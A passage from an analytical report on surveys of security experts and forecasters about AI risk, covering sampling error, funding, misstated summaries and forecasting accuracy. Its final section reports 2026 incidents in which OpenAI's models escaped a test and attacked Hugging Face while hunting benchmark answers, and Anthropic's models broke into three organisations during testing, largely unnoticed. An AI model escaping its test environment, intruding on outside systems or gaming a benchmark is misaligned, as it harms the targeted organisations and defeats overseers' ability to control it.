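| All experts, including the AI specialists | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
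| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI specialists gave almost the same answers as the experts as a whole. They expected more by 2030, but their median came from five people, so one different answer could have changed it considerably. The superforecasters' answers for 2050 differed noticeably from those of both groups.

That gap has since disappeared. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median year for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. The two surveys had different participants and definitions, so the comparison is loose. Even so, AI's progress since 2022 seems to have changed superforecasters' forecasts more than the experts' arguments did.

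### Whose forecasts about AI came true?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
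|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Other results from the tournament weaken the case that the experts understood AI better and that their higher estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts did so by more. The experts forecast that direct air capture would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and for AI that expectation happened to be right.

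Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. As individuals, neither group was more accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which these rules predict well.

The institute also divided participants into four bands by their accuracy over three years and found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, including extinction. The results so far therefore give little help in choosing between 1 percent and 6 percent. More questions will have answers in 2030.

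### What could explain the differences?

The list of answers a survey offers is the explanation with the most direct support, because the same people rank risks differently when the format changes. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth when MIT's panellists picked their top three concerns, but twentieth when they rated how severe each risk was. Some of this shift may come from who answered, since panellists rated severity only in their own areas of expertise but could choose any risk as a top concern.

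In spring 2026, LEAP approached causes in a third way, by asking its forecasters what might lead to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon was in a lower tier. A practitioner who put misuse first for IST might well have given LEAP the same answer as its forecasters, because 50 deaths are more likely to come from a power grid fault than from an engineered virus.

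IST could test this explanation by giving half of a new sample its own list and the other half MIT's. If misuse led by the same margin in both halves, the choice of list would be a poor explanation for the practitioners' ranking.

Self-selection into the survey could help explain the practitioners' early dates for AGI. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 85 percent of them identify or analyse AI's risks and opportunities, or develop strategies for them, as part of their jobs. But self-selection should also have raised their estimates of extinction risk, which were low, so it can't explain both results unless something else lowered the extinction estimates.

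Researchers could use MIT's data to check how much self-selection matters. MIT recruited 163 of its 272 panellists through 826 tracked invitations, and the rest through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. If the self-nominated panellists gave the same answers as the invited ones, that would count against self-selection as the explanation. The equivalent check for practitioners would be to poll officials chosen at random from a staff list. If their median date for AGI were close to 2032, that would show that IST's recruitment had not produced the early date.

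Security experts may judge AI differently because they know less about how it works. In Brandt and Segal's survey for CFR, 39 percent of respondents rated their familiarity with AI's technical development at four or five out of five, compared with 73 percent for international relations. The most common rating for AI was three, and 27 percent chose one or two. These ratings are self-assessments, and 55 percent of respondents had hands-on experience from using large language models every day at work.

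LEAP's results are evidence against this explanation, at least for forecasts of progress, because economists know less than computer scientists about training models but gave similar forecasts. For judgments of danger, Field found a link between worry and familiarity with AI safety, which is weak evidence for the explanation.

CFR could run a better test with its existing data by comparing respondents according to how familiar they say they are with AI. About 90 rated their familiarity at four or five and about 140 rated it lower, which is enough to detect a difference of roughly 13 percentage points. If both groups gave the same answers about military AI and war, technical knowledge would be unlikely to explain how foreign policy experts see that danger. So far CFR has published answers by age but not by familiarity or professional field. The MIT paper reports results only for its panel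 as a whole, but anyone can download the data and look for differences between professions.

People may notice the dangers their jobs have taught them to look for. This could explain the practitioners' concern about misuse, but so could the national framing of IST's question. Professional role fits MIT's result less well, since a panel drawn from many professions also chose weapons and cyberattacks most often.

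Role is a more promising explanation for the gap over extinction, if that gap is real. The superforecasters made their reputations on geopolitical questions, and in 2022 they also gave low estimates of the risk of extinction. People who follow world politics closely may learn to expect crises to end short of disaster. That expectation is right in most years, but it offers little guidance about an unprecedented technology.

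The strongest evidence against professional role as an explanation would be agreement between security officials and computer scientists on identical questions about danger. There was a good opportunity to test this in 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute helped IST with its questionnaire and surveyed its own panel while the practitioners were answering. One shared question would have allowed a first comparison, but the two surveys set very different death tolls for a catastrophe, so their answers can't be compared directly.

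## How far can these answers be relied on?

These polls are a fair guide to what some well-placed Americans who already work on AI think about its dangers, but a weak guide to the views of the whole security profession. Even a perfect poll of the profession would measure only its opinions, which could be mistaken. Research on expert forecasts suggests that officials are better at judging which of two things is more likely than at estimating how likely either one is.

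### How much error comes from small numbers?

Even if IST had drawn 111 names at random from a list of every US national security practitioner, chance would affect the results. For a result near 50 percent, the usual margin of error in percentage points is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of people, or about 9 points for 111 people. Nineteen out of twenty random samples would give a result within that margin of the true figure.

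| IST respondents | Margin near 50 percent | Example | Range in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 (everyone) | 9 points | 54% expect AI to raise the risk of US-China escalation | 45% to 63% |
| 42 (cyber section) | 15 points | 57% expect AI to favour cyber attackers | 42% to 72% |
| 25 (chemical and biological section) | 20 points | 52% expect AI to favour attackers | 32% to 72% |

Even if the sample had been random, sampling error could explain any of these three majorities. But 54 percent of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation and 7 percent expected it to lower that risk, and chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

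The 21-point lead of misuse over disinformation, 72 percent to 51, would also exceed the margin of error. That margin depends on how many respondents chose both, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report, but it is at most about 16 points.

### Why would a bigger sample not solve the problem?

IST did not draw names at random, so these margins leave out what is probably the larger source of error. In their foreword to the survey, Shanahan and Reiner describe the 100 or so respondents as "a sample size designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased", but asking more people only reduces the effect of chance. It doesn't correct for inviting the wrong mix of people. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies from readers, car owners and telephone subscribers, and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election.

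An invented example shows how large this error could be. Suppose one in five practitioners works on AI, and 70 percent of them fear a certain danger, compared with 40 percent of their colleagues. The figure for the whole profession would be 46 percent. In a sample like IST's, where 93 percent have worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, it would be about 68 percent. Surveying 10,000 people chosen in the same way would give about the same result.

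IST defends its sample by saying that it wanted people with relevant expertise and did not try to represent a wider population. According to Mauro's account of the launch event, Reiner added that the respondents work with the technology and have to make decisions about it. That is a good reason to survey them, especially if the aim is to get informed forecasts. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also call their respondents "one of the best barometers" of feeling in the national security community, and a "cross-section" of the establishment. Those descriptions would be justified only with a representative sample, which IST says it did not seek.

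CFR's respondents were unusually old, with 41 percent aged 65 or over. Few officials are still in their posts at that age, so many of the people who will handle AI policy in 2035 belong to age groups that CFR heard less from. The Atlantic Council found in 2023 that its older respondents were more optimistic about AI than its younger ones. If the same is true of CFR's members, its results understate the worry among experts of working age. Brandt and Segal give an age breakdown only for the forecast about who will build advanced AI, so nobody outside CFR can check whether older members were also more optimistic on the questions about war or institutions.

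IST also listed its answer options in a fixed order, which may have favored those near the top of each list. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that their format, including the fixed order, helped people finish the survey and kept the data clean. But shuffling the options for each respondent would not have lengthened the survey. In the cyber section, 70 percent chose the speed of attacks as a main challenge and 68 percent chose the lower barrier for unskilled attackers, so the ranking of those two is unreliable.

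The written answers need similar care. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used large language models to help find themes in the answers, then checked them by reading the full text. They describe the results in phrases such as "near-universal agreement" that the security community underestimates the pace of AI, often without giving a count. The written questions were optional, so this means agreement only among those who answered them. Some of these respondents also said that the community overestimates what AI can do now.

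### Who paid for the surveys?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported the survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) and was IST's partner in the project. FLI also campaigns on AI, and in October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Evidence that security officials are alarmed helps that cause. In IST's press release, FLI's Hamza Chaudhry says the survey should be a "wake up call for policymakers."

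IST says that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis and that supporters do not determine its conclusions. IST published several results that are awkward for FLI, which gives this claim some support. For example, most respondents put the chance of extinction below 1 percent, and almost as many leaned towards speed in AI development as towards safety.

A funder could still influence which subjects a survey covers, even if the answers are reported honestly. Shanahan and Reiner write that they set out to learn how policymakers weigh the risk of losing control of AI against its benefits. A survey paid for by a weapons manufacturer might have asked more about the danger of falling behind China.

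The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that promotes AI for public benefit, supported CFR's project, and CFR told respondents so at the top of the questionnaire. The foundation's interest in the answers is less obvious than FLI's. CFR describes itself as independent and nonpartisan and says it takes no institutional positions on policy. For some questions, the respondents' own interests may matter more than the funder's. About 23 of them worked for AI labs or infrastructure companies, and the survey asked whether such firms would gain power over governments.

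### What do experts outside the United States think?

The main polls contain little evidence about experts outside the United States. IST's respondents were all in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the results probably don't show what is typical elsewhere. Among CFR's respondents who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America, 5 percent in Europe and 3 percent (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific, although Brandt and Segal describe the respondents as "more than three hundred fifty voices from around the world". The latest Atlantic Council survey included one Chinese citizen and no Russians.

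Smaller studies add some views from US allies. The 134 Finnish officers mostly wanted their forces to use AI as widely as possible, and 64 experts asked about threats to Australia ranked wider access to dangerous capabilities first. Neither study shows how Chinese, Russian or Indian officials see these dangers.

This gap matters most for the question about war, because escalation depends on what both sides believe. If American and Chinese officials each expected the other country to hand decisions to fast, poorly tested systems, both sides would have reason to act early in a crisis. The danger would be different if Chinese officials instead believed that AI gave them better warning and more time, and an American poll could not show which they believed. Translating IST's questions for Chinese officers might not settle it, because officers who doubt that their answers are anonymous may give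 the official view.

### Do the published summaries match the answers?

Several public statements about these surveys make the findings sound stronger than they are.

| Statement | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years (Tkeshelashvili at the launch, in Mauro) | The median probability was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
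| 70% say AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of biological weapons, and 33% say it will within two to three years (Melissa Hopkins at the launch, in Mauro) | 33% said it already does, and 37% said it will within two to three years |
| "Only 12 percent think defense keeps pace" with attackers in biological and chemical weapons (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | 12% thought AI favours defence, and another 24% expected the two sides to advance roughly together |
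| More than 70% say a serious AI accident is the likeliest trigger for change (Brandt and Segal) | More than 70% said an accident would make AI governance more coherent if it happened |
| Almost 70% believe AI labs will be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035 (Brandt and Segal) | Almost 70% said labs and large technology firms would gain the most leverage from AI among non-state actors |

The first statement is the furthest from the data, because a person who gives an event a one-in-three chance thinks it probably won't happen. In the same answer at the launch, Tkeshelashvili said that "a sizable minority" fears AI will slip out of human hands, which is closer to what the survey found.

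Hopkins' two figures add up to 103 percent, which is impossible when each respondent can choose only one answer. Hopkins seems to have mistaken the combined total of 70 percent for the share who think the risk has already risen. This error doubles the reported share who hold that view, which was the point respondents disagreed on.

The claim that an accident is the likeliest trigger comes from Brandt and Segal's short summary of the survey. In the questionnaire, CFR asked how much each of seven events would shift respondents' forecasts "if it occurred within the next three years," not how likely the events were. An event could have a large effect and still be unlikely. More than 70 percent of respondents also said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, so the same reasoning would make a treaty the likeliest trigger too. Brandt and Segal report both results correctly in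 the full findings.

All five statements make respondents sound more worried or more certain than they were. This may be unintentional, since people remember striking findings better than dull ones. To their credit, IST and CFR published enough detail for readers to find the mistakes. But a journalist or official who reads only the summaries will get too pessimistic an impression.

One result in the full IST survey is worth checking against the raw data. More than a third of respondents gave the highest rating, "extremely concerned", to the lack of international norms for military AI. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, nobody gave that rating to any other diplomatic risk, even though the lowest average for any risk was 2.83 out of 5. People who are extremely concerned about one diplomatic risk are usually extremely concerned about at least one more, so the result may be an error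 in recording or charting the answers.

### How good are experts at predicting politics?

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 28,000 forecasts on world affairs from 284 experts (Long Now Foundation, 2007). For a typical question, experts gave the chances that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. An essay in Cato Unbound, an online debate journal, reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simple formulas that predict more of the same.

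The average combined two groups with different results. The group Tetlock called hedgehogs, because they explained everything with one big idea, did worse than random guessing would have. Those he called foxes, because they drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more, did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the formulas, though not by much.

Some objections partly excuse the experts. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that the questions offered only reasonable answers, so experts couldn't show that they knew better than to predict, for example, that an economy would grow a million percent. They were also probably answering many of the survey questions off the top of their heads, with nothing at stake. But as Collins notes, this doesn't explain why they did so badly in their own fields, where they should have had better methods.

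A later study, *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* compared specialists' and generalists' forecasts of whether states would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years. Specialists gave a higher probability to a case in which the state acquired them than to one in which it did not about 97 percent of the time, and generalists did so about 89 percent of the time. The specialists' advantage was larger for longer-range forecasts. The questions may have been fairly easy, however, because few countries ever come close to building a bomb.

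Specialists can learn from decades of cases of nuclear proliferation, which changes slowly, but AI changes quickly and has no such record. IST's nuclear specialists may therefore deserve more trust on which states would be tempted to automate a missile launch than on how often an AI warning system would fail.

Tetlock's simple formulas are also hard to apply to AI, because it isn't clear what "more of the same" means. No AI system has yet killed millions of people, and extending that record gives a very low chance of catastrophe. But AI capabilities have improved quickly for years, and if that trend continues, systems in 2035 will be far more powerful than any that produced the safe record.

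### Are security officials too sure of themselves?

The most relevant test of security officials is Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). It covers 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at four defence colleges in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO system. They estimated the probability that statements about world affairs were true, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

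Statements that officials thought 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they thought 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Friedman also scored the officials by the squared gap between each probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50 percent to everything would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials did worse than 0.25.

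These were quick survey answers, and formal intelligence work can produce different results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were not confident enough. IST's survey is much closer to Friedman's test than to formal analysis, because respondents had 30 to 50 minutes to answer more than 70 questions, or less than 45 seconds for each.

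Friedman's results do not justify adjusting IST's figures, for example by treating a 1 percent estimate of extinction as 30 percent. Friedman's questions covered ordinary facts and events, and many of the statements were true. For human extinction, there are no past cases to show how often people are wrong.

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown, and this finding may carry over more easily. For example, half of them might estimate the chance that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, while the other half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent.

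IST asked respondents for the chance that AI operates outside human control. It could have asked half of them for the chance that AI stays under human control instead. If the two answers also added up to 110 percent, with both equally inflated, the 33 percent figure would be about five points too high. An error of that size would matter little, and it is small compared with the uncertainty about what "outside human control" meant.

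Friedman also tried to reduce overconfidence by having some officials, chosen at random, first spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials. Pollsters who ask about AI could easily add this step.

### Does this evidence apply to ranking threats?

Most of the best-known results from these polls are rankings, which nobody can score the way Tetlock scored forecasts. If respondents rank misuse as the "greatest threat" to the United States and nothing terrible happens by 2036, the ranking may have been wrong, or the country may have been lucky or well defended. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that, in general, vaguely worded forecasts may be impossible to judge later. Respondents who never learn whether they were right also have no way to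 improve.

Ranking threats is also partly a value judgement, so better forecasting would not settle every disagreement. Two officials may agree on every probability and still disagree about whether a stolen election is worse than a week without electricity.

Some evidence suggests, though, that rankings are more reliable than probabilities. Friedman found that officials could generally tell which statements were more likely to be true, even though their percentages were far off. The specialists in the nuclear study were also good at telling more likely cases from less likely ones. If this skill extends to AI, the practitioners' view that misuse is a more likely source of harm than some other threats deserves more trust than the exact number they give for any one threat.

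That condition may well not hold, because the officials in Friedman's study compared statements about familiar subjects, while IST's respondents had to compare biological weapons with the slow loss of human skills. Pollsters could make the rankings testable by adding a few precise questions, such as how likely it is that a government will blame an AI-assisted cyberattack for at least 100 deaths by the end of 2028. If the respondents who ranked misuse first proved accurate on such questions, their ranking would carry more weight.

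### What happened just after the survey closed?

IST's survey closed on 15 July 2026, one day before the public learned of the first of several serious AI security incidents, so its answers could not reflect public reports of them. The dates of the attacks come from Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

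| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations |
| 30 April | IST and CFR open their surveys |
| 16 June | CFR closes its survey |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models break out of a test and attack Hugging Face |
| 15 July | IST closes its survey |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
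| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |

The attack on Hugging Face ended two days before the survey closed, and Anthropic's earliest incident dates from about when the survey opened. The incidents were publicly disclosed after the survey closed, but Tkeshelashvili's statement in IST's press release that they "all happened after the survey closed" is incorrect.

The difference matters for the question about loss of control, because some respondents may have counted a temporary escape as "outside human control". One happened while the survey was open, so for them the right answer was close to 100 percent. If IST asked the question again today, the median could be much higher even if nobody had become more worried about a permanent loss of control.

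The details also bear on whether operators could regain control of a system in cyberspace, which 48 percent of the cyber respondents said depends entirely on implementation. Even with a good off switch, operators can't stop a system if they don't know it has escaped. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible for an attack until after Hugging Face had disclosed it. According to Chan, two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed either.

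Other details are less alarming. OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a benchmark test, and most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. A respondent could reasonably see the incident as a sign of poor security at one company. A poll in the last week of July might have measured shock more than considered judgement, because people tend to overrate dangers that come easily to mind.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, in the middle of the survey. IST could therefore learn something about the effect of news by comparing answers given before and after the release. With about 55 people in each group, however, it could only distinguish a difference of about 19 points or more from chance.

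Tkeshelashvili says in the press release that the findings can serve as a baseline. A later survey would be a better test if it asked the same 111 people, because a new group recruited through IST's contacts might differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the incidents. If the same people answered differently, they would at least have changed their minds.
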